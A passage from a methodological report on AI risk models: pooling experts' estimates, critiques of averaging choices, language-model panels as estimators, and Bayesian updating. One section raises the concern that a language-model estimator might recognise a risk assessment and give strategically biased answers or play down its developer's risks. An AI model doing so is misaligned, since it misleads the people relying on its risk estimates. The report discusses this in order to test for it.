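Once the analyst has chosen the experts' weights, the analyst can pool their estimates before or after running the model. To pool before the run, the analyst averages the answers at each node and runs the model once on those averages. To pool after the run, the analyst runs the model separately for each expert and averages the totals.

Suppose two equally weighted experts estimate two steps that must both succeed:

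| Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Pooled before | Pooled after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | (0.09 + 0.09)/2 = 0.09 |

The gap is the covariance of the experts' answers across the two steps. If p and q are an expert's answers,

average of pq = average of p × average of q + covariance of p and q.

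In the first row, Expert 1 is 0.4 above the average on both steps and Expert 2 is 0.4 below it on both. The product of the deviations is 0.16 for each expert, so the covariance is 0.16. In the second row, the covariance is −0.16.

The gap between the two methods can grow quickly as a chain gets longer. If one expert answers 0.9 for each of nine steps and another answers 0.6, averaging their answers before running the model gives a 7.5% chance of completing the chain, while averaging the model's results afterward gives 20%.

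### Whether consistently high answers are bias or knowledge

Baker and Olaleye (2013) found in *Combining Experts* that pooling experts' probabilities before running the model gives smaller and less variable errors. The differences were often small on average in their simulation, but with real data they could be large enough to matter for individual decisions. Olaleye (2013) explains in *Effects of Different Methods of Aggregation of Probabilities* that some experts are optimistic or pessimistic about everything, so their errors build up when the analyst multiplies each expert's answers together before pooling.

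Suppose a model multiplies two probabilities whose true values are a and b, and n experts estimate both. Their errors average zero and are independent between experts, but each expert's errors on the two probabilities have covariance c. Averaging the experts' results after running the model then gives an expected value of ab + c, while averaging their estimates before running it gives ab + c/n. With true values of 0.5 and 0.4, nine experts and a covariance of 0.02, averaging after gives 0.22 and averaging before gives about 0.202, compared with a true product of 0.20. Neither order removes an error that all the experts share.

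Under this argument, an expert's consistency is a mistake, but it could also reflect a coherent view about something that affects both steps. Suppose, in the earlier example, that one expert believes defenses are weak, the other believes they are strong, and they are equally likely to be right. Pooling their estimates before running the model would then give 0.20 instead of the correct 0.24.

The analyst therefore has to find out why the experts disagree. Their written reasons may show that they dispute a fact, such as the state of companies' defenses. Their answers to seed questions on unrelated subjects may instead show that one expert overestimates everything. If neither explains the disagreement, the analyst can report both totals.

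### Drawing a whole run from one expert

Murray and colleagues' simulation for their ransomware model combines the experts after running the model, because each run takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. After many runs, the totals form a mixture of the nine experts' distributions, whose mean is the average of their nine means. If an expert thinks AI will attract many new criminals but hardly help them break in, both estimates are used in the same run. If the simulation instead picked an expert separately for each of the ten nodes, only about one run in 387 million would use the same expert throughout.

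The method also avoids averaging the experts' best guesses, which in this study were modes. Murray and colleagues warn that averaging modes across experts is unsound because the result isn't a meaningful statistic of the mixture of their distributions. For example, two experts might both give 10 as the most likely number of groups while their distributions have means of 11 and 25. The average of the modes is 10, but the mixture's mean is 18.

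This kind of sampling is impossible when separate panels answer for separate nodes, because nobody has supplied a full set of values. Suppose one panel's members answer 0.9 and 0.1 for access, and another's give the same answers for spreading. Pairing high answers with high ones gives an average product of 0.41, pairing high with low gives 0.09, and pairing at random gives 0.25. The answers don't show which pairing is right, so the analyst needs a question that links the panels, such as how strong companies' defenses are.

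### The two orders in a network of 49 nodes

Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen (2018), in *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions*, compared pooling before and after running a Bayesian network about how travelers find their way around airports, using survey answers from 99 people. Pooling before running the network gave an 81% chance that a traveler finds the way effectively, and pooling afterward gave 75%. For "human factors", such as spatial skills and anxiety, the chances of a good level were 80% and 71%, respectively. Nobody knew the true values, so the comparison can't show which order was more accurate.

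Pooling the experts' probabilities before running the model was more convenient because it produced one network that the researchers could easily query or update. Pooling afterward required them to change 99 networks each time, but keeping the networks separate let them see how widely the answers varied and compare groups of respondents.

In the pooled network, which combined all respondents' beliefs, female travelers had a lower chance of good human factors than male travelers (78% against 84%). When the researchers instead averaged the separate networks by respondents' gender, female respondents gave travelers a higher chance than male respondents did (74% against 68%). Confusing these comparisons would mix up the travelers' gender with the respondents'. A risk modeler could similarly confuse the effect of skilled attackers with the opinions of skilled experts.

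Farr and colleagues also say that pooling after running the model has the advantage of preserving the network's conditional independence. Each expert's network does keep it, but the average may not. In the opening example, one expert answers 0.9 for each step and the other answers 0.1 for each, and both can regard the steps as independent. In the average of their distributions, though, success at the first step raises the probability of success at the second from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, because it is evidence that the more optimistic expert is right.

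### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Analysts can apply it to probabilities or to odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). For the two pairs of experts in the opening example, the choices give:

| Average | Order | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Before | 0.25 | 0.25 |
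| Arithmetic | After | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Geometric, probabilities | Either | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Geometric, odds | Before | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Geometric, odds | After | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Taking the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities gives the same result before or after multiplying along a chain of steps. But if two experts answer 0.9 and 0.1 for a single step, the geometric mean is 0.3 for success and 0.3 for failure, which don't add up to 1. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.5 for each.

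The geometric mean is much more sensitive to very small answers than the arithmetic mean. If one expert says 1% and another says 0.01%, the arithmetic mean is about 0.5%, and it would hardly change if the second expert said 0.0001%. The geometric mean would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. Using the geometric mean makes sense if experts are typically wrong by some multiplicative factor. If one of the experts is right and the analyst doesn't know which, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability.

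For whole distributions, the arithmetic average is called a linear pool and the geometric average a logarithmic pool. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* illustrates both with two experts. The linear pool kept a peak for each expert and had a 95% interval from 0.40 to 2.79. The logarithmic pool gave most weight to values where the experts' distributions overlapped, and its interval was narrower, from 0.77 to 2.22. Unlike the linear pool, the logarithmic pool also gave the same result whether the researchers pooled the experts' distributions before or after updating on data.

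### Averaging probabilities or percentiles

An analyst can combine three experts' ranges by averaging the probabilities they give to each value, which produces a linear pool, or by averaging their percentiles. In the earlier example of attempts per group, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles were 10, 20 and 40 for the first expert; 15, 30 and 60 for the second; and 70, 80 and 90 for the third. With equal weights, the linear pool has a 90% range from 11 to 88, while averaging the percentiles gives a range from 32 to 63.

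Both methods give the same mean, because the mean of the averaged percentiles is the average of the experts' means. But averaging percentiles gives a narrower range, which excludes all three experts' medians. In the invented ransomware model, with the other nodes at their best guesses, the upper end of this range corresponds to $127 million a year, compared with $176 million for the wider range. Averaging percentiles can be reasonable when experts have similar information and differ mainly because of random error, but it hides disagreements about the facts.

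### How a survey of AI risk produced 1.6%

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, shows how much these choices can matter. It used a version of Carlsmith's six-step chain to estimate the chance that an AI system beyond human control causes a catastrophe, assuming people build human-level AI. In a survey, 42 people interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step. The averages for the steps ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. Respondents' direct estimates of the total averaged 23.2%.

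The essay then used a method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about the apparent absence of alien civilizations. 5,000 times, a computer drew a random respondent's answer separately for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers. About half the products were below 3%, and the geometric mean of odds across all the products was 1.6%. The essay concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

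Mixing the answers and taking a geometric mean both lowered the figure. The same survey gives these approximate results:

| Treatment of the answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed across respondents | 9.7% | 1.6% |

The type of average clearly mattered most, although missing answers make the rows slightly hard to compare. It changed the result by a factor of six or more, while mixing the answers changed it by a factor of less than two. The simulation wasn't needed for the 9.7% figure, because drawing each step independently is equivalent to pooling before the run. Multiplying the six arithmetic means gives almost the same number.

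Critics objected to both choices. One imagined a respondent who answers 10% for each of six steps and another who answers 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing the two people's answers across steps and taking the arithmetic mean of the results gives 2.6%. Mixing treats each person as right about some steps and wrong about others, but the critic thought it more likely that such people differ in their whole outlook.

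Another critic pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7%, so the overall risk can't be 1.6%. Similarly, if the chance of an event is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the overall chance is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%.

Defenders of the geometric mean cite two large comparisons in which it combined people's forecasts better than the arithmetic mean did. That could justify using it on the 42 respondents' own totals, which gives 2.3%. The comparisons are a weak reason to use it on the 5,000 products, which nobody gave as forecasts and which the essay treats as possible worlds. The products also come from disagreement between people, which is not the same as a distribution of worlds. Two people might both answer 50% for a step, one because they think it depends on chance and the other because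 they think it is either nearly certain or nearly impossible but don't know which.

The essay is right that an average can hide a split between very low and very high estimates. But its evidence supports reporting that split rather than replacing 17% with 1.6%.

### What to publish besides the pooled figure

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make it easier to find the source of a disagreement than words such as "significantly" do. A pooled total loses that advantage unless the analyst also publishes what went into it. Suppose three experts accept the invented ransomware model's figures of 100 groups and $200,000 per success but disagree about the rest:

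| Expert | Attempts per group | Success rate | Annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10% | $40 million |
| B | 60 | 10% | $120 million |
| C | 20 | 30% | $120 million |

Pooling the experts' answers after running the model gives $93 million, and pooling them before gives $111 million. Neither figure shows that B and C agree on the total for different reasons. If B is right, deterring attempts would address the extra damage, while C's answers suggest that weak defenses are the cause. The analyst can find such differences by replacing one expert's value at a node with another's and recalculating. For example, replacing A's number of attempts with B's eliminates the entire difference between their totals.

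The analyst should also separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. The variance of the mixture is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. In this example, the experts' means have a standard deviation of $38 million. If each expert's own distribution has a standard deviation of $30 million, disagreement accounts for 61% of the variance. In that case, further discussion among the experts might help more than collecting data on points they already agree about.

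In the published ransomware model, the human experts' mean total was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated totals, so a minority of very high results must have raised the mean. Grouping the runs by expert would show whether those results came mainly from one expert or from the upper ends of several experts' ranges.

### Experts who reject the model and averages of several models

Pooling experts' probabilities before running the model requires every expert to answer about the same nodes. Farr and colleagues assume that their respondents accept the network's structure, but some experts won't. Leaving them out means the result reflects only the views of people who accept the modeler's account of the risk, while pressing them to answer produces numbers they don't believe.

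Pooling after running the model lets experts who reject its structure supply a total from their own model or a direct estimate. Suppose seven experts who accept the model average $40 million, and two who reject it average $130 million. The average for all nine is $60 million. Readers need all three figures, because the $20 million increase from including the two comes from a disagreement about the model's structure, which better estimates at its nodes would not resolve.

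Modelers can also build several models themselves. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop whose participants increasingly agreed that the field will need more than one model, partly because a model that judges whether risk has crossed a threshold may not be suited to comparing defenses. Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging models with different assumptions and point to Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it has predicted outcomes. For example, if two models start with equal weight and give an event probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, their weights become 80% and 20% after the event happens.

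In weather forecasting, this method has produced well-calibrated forecasts with narrower ranges than a plain collection of models. But weather forecasters can check their predictions every day. Models of AI catastrophes have no comparable record of tested predictions, so the weights given to them would depend almost entirely on the modelers' initial opinions.

Jenner suggested, without much enthusiasm, averaging chain models with models in which many routes lead to disaster, since their biases would partly cancel. In the earlier example where the true chance was 40%, the nine-step chain gave 7% and the nine-route model gave 91%. Their average is 49%, which is much closer to the true chance than either estimate, but only because the two biases happened to be similar in size.

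Jackson and colleagues think agreement about priorities may matter more than agreement about totals. If one model estimates annual damage at $40 million and another at $400 million, but both rank backups above staff training as a defense, a company can act on the ranking. That agreement is stronger evidence when the models come from different teams with different experts and data, because models built on the same baselines can agree by sharing a mistake.

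## Using language models to estimate the numbers

Because qualified experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues used language models to make the thousands of estimates in eight of their nine cyber models. Language models are also much faster and cheaper than experts. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with them, a full two-round panel took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

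### How a panel of language models works

Lorenz and Fritz's procedure, Scalable Delphi, copies the steps of a human study:

1. The analyst writes an evidence package, which describes the quantity, the scenario, the baseline and the AI system's abilities.
2. The analyst gives several copies of a language model different personas. One persona might be a malware analyst from an antivirus laboratory and another a compliance officer.
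3. Each copy separately gives a best guess, a range and reasons.
4. Another copy acts as mediator. It summarizes the spread of answers and the main arguments without naming panelists or recommending a value.
5. Each panelist reads the summary and keeps or revises its answer.
6. A program pools the final answers.

The SaferAI version leaves out the fourth and fifth steps because, in early trials, a second round made little difference to the quality of the estimates. Instead, it puts more work into the first answer by prompting the language model to break the benchmark task into steps, judge how hard they are, make an initial estimate and consider what its range implies before giving final numbers.

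| | Murray and colleagues | Lorenz and Fritz |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, on separate panels |
| Panel | Five personas | Five personas |
| Rounds | One | Two, with a mediator, when repeating human studies |
| Pooling | Simulation runs that each use one persona | Mean, median or equal-weight pool |
| Human role | One specialist checks every value for implausible answers | Specifying the problem |

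### Predicting hidden benchmark results

Nobody knows the true values in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on numbers they could check. They hid one AI system's benchmark result, showed the panel the other systems' results with descriptions of each system, and asked for the missing number. This test used a single round. The correlations between estimates and true results ran from 0.91 to 0.98, and the average errors, in percentage points, were:

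| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Averaging the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

Memorized answers don't explain this accuracy, because the errors were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench scores without showing any other results. The panels also used the evidence they received. Their estimates for Cybench and CyberGym were no better than noise when the names of the AI systems and benchmarks were hidden.

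But estimating a hidden score is much easier than estimating harm. One panelist reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than a system that scored 38% and stronger than one that scored 22.5%, so its score was probably around 30%. An expert who estimates how many criminal groups would use a future AI system has no such known values above and below to compare. On CyberGym, the panels made their largest error when the hidden system had outperformed every system they could see, and forward-looking risk models routinely require estimates about such systems.

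A high correlation can also hide large errors. An estimator that halved every true value would still have a correlation of 1. On BountyBench, much of the correlation came from the difference between task types, because AI systems patch flaws far more often than they detect them. Within a single task type, the correlation averaged only 0.71.

The stated ranges did worse than the best guesses. They contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The panelists had given "plausible" ranges rather than 90% intervals, but an analyst who used them as 90% intervals in a simulation would understate the uncertainty. If the errors follow a bell curve, ranges that contain 39% of true values would have to be 3.2 times as wide to contain 90%, and those that contain 80% would have to be 1.3 times as wide. These factors apply only to benchmark scores.

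### Comparisons with human experts

Murray and colleagues compared their simulated experts' estimates with those of the nine people on the ransomware panel. The language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of counts and damages were often lower, by as much as 70%. The increase in total risk from AI was sometimes more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the model's.

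Moderate gaps are enough to produce a tenfold difference, because the risk model multiplies the values. If the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack are each 55% lower, their product is 0.45³ ≈ 0.09 of the original, or about 11 times lower.

Murray and colleagues suggest that language models may underestimate risk systematically, but the rerun by Lorenz and Fritz shows that the direction depends on the language model. For the most capable AI system, the median final answers were:

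| Estimator | Groups | Attempts per group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Replacing one language model with the other changes the number of attempts almost 19-fold. The written reasons don't explain the gap. Both panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and the capacity of ransomware organizations, but they drew very different numbers from them. (A further gap, on ransom payments, came from the ambiguous wording of the question.)

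A model's agreement with people also depends on which people the analyst chooses. In the malware pilot, the two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was within 5.0 points of Panel A on average, so it was at least 11.6 points from Panel B on average. Repeating the 25% baseline for every puzzle would have come within about 6 points of Panel B. An analyst should therefore calculate how closely the unchanged baseline matches the human answers before treating a model's close match as a sign of skill.

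For their third comparison, Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both language models gave medians of about 65 millimeters, roughly half the human median of 120, even though the original study could have been in their training data. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, the panels' estimates were closest to those of the human experts near known baselines and furthest from them where everyone had to extrapolate.

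### Harder tasks with less uplift

In the SaferAI version, the language model sometimes estimated less uplift from a more capable AI system, although by definition that system could do everything a weaker one could. Like the human panelist who found a harder puzzle merely more tedious, the language model may have based its estimates on how relevant each task was to the attack instead of on everything the system could do. Murray and colleagues also think they may have ranked the tasks incorrectly.

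The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily, but this may be partly because the experts saw all the task descriptions at once. Showing a language model every level together would probably remove most reversals, but reversals are a useful sign that the estimator has misunderstood the question.

### How narrow ranges made AI appear to reduce risk

In two of the nine risk models, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimates implied that the AI systems of late 2025 would reduce total damage. One reason, given in the language model's explanations, was that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. The other reason was the shape of the ranges.

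The baseline ranges were often wide and skewed, while the language model's tended to be narrower and more symmetric. In the small-company ransomware model, the baseline of 10 groups has a PERT mean of 13.5 if its range of 1 to 40 is treated as the minimum and maximum. Suppose a language model's estimate is that AI would raise the best guess to 11, with a range of 8 to 15. The new mean, calculated the same way, is (8 + 4 × 11 + 15)/6 ≈ 11.2. The mean falls by 17% even though the best guess rises by 10%. If both changed by the same percentages at three nodes, the total would fall by 43%.

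An analyst can avoid this by asking for AI's effect as a multiplier and applying it to the whole baseline distribution. A multiplier of 1.1 would raise the mean from 13.5 to about 14.9. The multiplier also needs a range, since AI's effect is uncertain.

Narrow ranges also understate the uncertainty about future systems. The human experts' totals became more heavy-tailed as AI capability rose, which makes sense because nobody had observed the most capable systems. The language model's totals showed no such pattern.

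### Why personas add little diversity

A persona changes the role a language model is told to play, but every copy has the same training. In the ransomware rerun, Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the answers differed between personas and between base models, in percentage points per question:

| Comparison | First round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same language model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
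| Same persona, different language models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Mediation removed most of the small differences between personas and hardly affected the gap between the language models. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the average estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

If the errors of five personas have a correlation of 0.9, the panel is equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 independent experts, so its final spread is a very poor measure of how wrong the average might be. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models as signs of uncertainty instead. Base models also share a lot of training text, so their disagreement is likely to understate the uncertainty.

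### What it means when 241 language models agree

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The wording came from the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues:

| Respondents | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
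|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

If the 241 answers were independent and unbiased, their average would have a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points, which would be implausibly precise for a question on which researchers disagree so widely. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models to respond. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the explanations. If all the models learned from the same surveys, asking 241 of them adds little information beyond what those surveys contain.

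Newer models agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points for those released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 for later ones. This could mean that better models are converging on the truth, or that they share more training data or similar training methods. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until someone runs that test, disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because it at least shows that the estimate depends on the choice of model.

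### Language models as a source of priors

A language model can also supply a prior, a starting estimate that researchers later update with data. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) did this in *AutoElicit* for linear models, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. They asked a language model for the likely mean and standard deviation of each weight, repeated the request with 100 rephrased descriptions of the task, and combined the 100 resulting bell curves into one prior.

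One test used home-sensor data to detect urinary infections in people with dementia. The data were private, so the language models could not have memorized them. With the elicited priors, the predictive model reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labeled examples, 220 days earlier in the study than with a prior that contained almost no information. Capstick and colleagues also gave the language models the data and asked them for predictions directly, but this worked less well. The language models did not consistently revise their predictions as the rules of probability require. This suggests that risk modelers can take the prior from a language model but should calculate the update separately.

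The infection data could expose a bad prior within months, but there may never be any data for a node that represents a rare catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues add that nodes in AI risk models may be much more ambiguous than a clinical prediction. They also describe a study by David Selby and colleagues, in which language models gave informative priors but favored well-documented contexts and were inconsistent with one another. Modelers most need priors for new kinds of attack that AI makes possible, but the priors are likely to be worst there because these attacks, unlike ransomware against companies, are not well documented.

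### When AI estimates the risk from AI

Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates for the SaferAI models, and its own Cybench score defined the level of "current" AI in them. This is circular, because Claude was estimating how much a system like itself would help criminals.

Jackson and colleagues warn that an estimator built the same way as the system under assessment may share its blind spots. For example, if both lack knowledge of how attacks fail in practice, the estimator may not detect that the other system's plans wouldn't work. They also worry that more capable systems might recognize a risk assessment and give strategically biased answers. Even without any strategy, a language model's answers could be biased if its training taught it to play down the dangers of its developer's products.

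A modeler can test for some of this by describing one AI system under several developers' names and asking language models from each developer to estimate its uplift. Suppose a language model puts the chance of gaining access at 0.55 when the system is attributed to the language model's own developer and 0.60 when it is attributed to a competitor. In the invented ransomware model, changing only the name would then change the estimate of annual damage by $4 million. The test can't detect a blind spot that every language model shares, or an estimator that recognizes the test.

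Showing that a language model's estimates are accurate may not be enough for people to accept them. Jackson and colleagues note that policymakers may trust human judgment more than an automated estimate that performs as well. A company that relied on its own language model to show that its next model is safe would also face the same conflict of interest as one that relied on its own staff.

### The forecasting record

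Language models have become very good at predicting events. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human benchmark comes from a single exercise in 2024. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

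A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human benchmark. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a large panel of language models isn't necessarily better than a small, well-chosen one.

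Little of this record concerns the kind of question used to parameterize a risk model. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases of economic and other statistics. Forecasts on those questions can eventually be checked against public records, but a risk model needs estimates for questions such as "What share of attackers with this AI system would spread through a network?", which may never have a recorded answer.

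The market questions also come with a current price, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten that price, so staying close to it is a good strategy. No market has tested a risk model's baseline, and a language model that stays as close to that baseline will reproduce any errors in it.

Tests on past events are even weaker evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, advises against trusting claims of superiority based on questions that were already settled, because information about the outcomes can leak into the test. Seed questions for a language model therefore need answers that become known only after it has responded.

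### Uses the evidence supports

Language models are already useful for preparing a human study. A trial run with a model can reveal ambiguous questions and show which nodes contribute most to the total before anyone pays an expert. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions directly on their exact results without further validation, but they think such estimates can help with relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to examine first.

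Language models may also save experts' time on attack steps with well-supported baselines. If the models drafted answers to the 30 questions about attack steps in the published ransomware study and the experts reviewed a sample of six, each expert would have 26 questions per round instead of 50. The experts should still answer all 20 questions about frequencies and damage, where the models differed most from people and from one another. Human judgment is also safer for extreme losses and for capabilities far beyond those of existing systems.

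Cheap reruns make several checks practical:

1. Use language models from at least three developers, and report each one's total as well as the pooled figure.
2. Keep the first-round answers, since mediation can make a panel look more certain than it is.
3. Ask important questions in ten or more wordings. If the answers vary widely, clarify the question before pooling them.
4. Change the evidence. Removing a relevant test result should move the estimate, and adding an irrelevant one should not. Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations to the sea-level study, and GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. That shows a response to the evidence, though not that its size was right.
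5. Show some copies a false baseline to measure anchoring.
6. Flag any estimate that falls as AI capability rises, and any node where the best guess goes up but the fitted mean goes down.
7. Score the ranges on new seed questions, and widen them if they miss too often.
8. Have human experts answer a random sample of the questions before they see the language models' answers. Include counts and damages in the sample, because close agreement on probabilities alone can coexist with a tenfold gap in the total.

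## Updating the experts' numbers with incidents and test results

Estimates go out of date, whether people or language models supplied them. Touzet and colleagues argue that modelers should keep revising an AI risk model as evaluations, incidents and attempts to break safeguards produce new data. Bayes' rule lets them do this without repeating the whole elicitation. The modeler multiplies the prior probability of each possible value of a node by the chance of seeing the new data if that value were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For probabilities and yearly rates, a convenient choice of prior reduces this to addition.

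### Updating a probability and a rate

The beta distribution suits probabilities. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and carries as much information as a record of a successes and b failures. After s successes in n new trials, it becomes Beta(a + s, b + n − s).

Suppose an expert's estimate of the chance that a novice completes a laboratory step matches Beta(3, 17), which has a mean of 3/20 = 15% and a 90% range from about 4% to 30%. Ten novices then try the step in a trial, and all fail. The failures add 10 to the second parameter, giving Beta(3, 27), with a mean of 3/30 = 10%. But people in a trial may have less time or motivation than an attacker. If the modeler counts each attempt as 0.3 of a real case, the failures add 3 instead of 10, giving Beta(3, 20), with a mean of 13%.

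The gamma distribution serves the same purpose for incidents per year. Gamma(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/*b* and carries as much information as observing *a* incidents in *b* years. After *k* incidents in *t* years, it becomes Gamma(*a* + *k*, *b* + *t*). An expert whose prior is Gamma(2, 1) expects two incidents a year. One incident in the next half-year gives Gamma(3, 1.5), whose mean is still 2 because the new data match the expected rate. If only a quarter of incidents are reported, half a year of records is equivalent to an eighth of a year with full reporting, and the update gives Gamma(3, 1.125), with a mean of about 2.7.

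### How much weight the expert's estimate gets

The sum a + b measures the strength of a beta prior in trials. The modeler can calculate it from the mean m and variance v of the expert's distribution:

strength = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

An expert's estimate of 15%, expressed as Beta(3, 17), counts as much as 20 trials. Another expert might also say 15% but give a 90% range from 11% to 19%, which counts as much as about 200 trials. If ten new trials all fail, the first expert's estimate falls to 10%, while the second's falls only to 14.3%.

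An overconfident expert's estimate thus changes too slowly as data come in. If seed questions suggest that the first expert's standard deviation should be twice as large, the prior is worth only about four trials, and ten failures lower the estimate to 4.5%. The same problem arises if the modeler adds up the strengths of a panel's priors. Nine experts whose priors are worth 20 trials each draw on much of the same evidence, so together their priors are worth less than 180 trials. It is safer to update each expert's distribution separately and give more weight to the experts who thought the new data more likely.

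### When the prior and the data conflict

Before combining the expert's prior with the data, the modeler can calculate how likely the data would be if the prior were right. Under Beta(3, 17), ten failures in ten trials have a 27% chance, so that result doesn't conflict with the prior. Seven or more successes have only a 0.2% chance. With exactly seven, ordinary updating gives 33%, a compromise far from both the expert's 15% and the observed 70%.

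When test results conflict with an expert's estimate, modelers have reason to find out why. The trial may have been easier than a real attack, or the expert may have misread the question. Modelers can also prepare for conflict by using a robust mixture, which combines an informative prior with a vague one. *From priors to performance* (2026) compares this method with others. Suppose the expert's prior gets 80% of the weight and a prior that treats every probability as equally likely gets 20%. After seven successes in ten trials, the weight on the expert's prior falls to 7% and the estimate rises to 64%. After no successes in ten, that weight rises to 92% and the estimate is still about 10%.

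### Discounting loosely relevant data

Counting each trial as 0.3 of a real case is an example of a power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. A power prior raises the likelihood of the older or less relevant data to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 discards the data and 1 gives them full weight. As *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) explains, N observations with a power of 0.3 count as about 0.3 × N observations.

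Statisticians have developed ways to choose the power from the data. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) describes a method that sets the power by how well the old and new data agree. Another method gives the power its own prior and updates that too, but it discounts old data even when they agree with the new, according to *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022). These methods need data on the quantity of interest, and an AI risk modeler seldom has any on real attacks. Without such data, the modeler has to elicit the power from experts too, and should show the result for several values.

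Discounting also can't correct a bias. Suppose novices in trials always fail because they have only eight weeks, while real attackers can take a year. At a weight of 0.3, 1,000 failed trials would lower the estimate from 15% to 0.9%, although none of them tested what attackers could do in a year. In this case, the modeler should ask experts how the longer period would change the success rate, or cap the total weight of the trials.

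### What zero events can show

A run of failures can rule out high probabilities but hardly distinguishes between low ones. The chance of ten failures in a row is 3% if the true success rate is 30%, 90% if it is 1%, and 99.9% if it is 0.01%. The prior therefore almost entirely determines whether the estimate ends up near 1% or 0.01%.

The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence. In the biological risk survey described earlier, specialists put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI systems reached certain capabilities. Someone who thought those two rates equally likely and then saw ten years without an epidemic would raise their probability for the lower rate only from 50% to 53%.

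An expert may be unable to give a full probability distribution for a rare failure, such as a safeguard letting a dangerous request through, but willing to say, "I'm 90% sure it fails at most once in 1,000 requests." *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement like this. The analyst considers every prior that fits the statement, updates each one, and reports the least favorable answer.

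Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the failure rate is at most 1 in 100. The least favorable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 100. After n independent tests without a failure,

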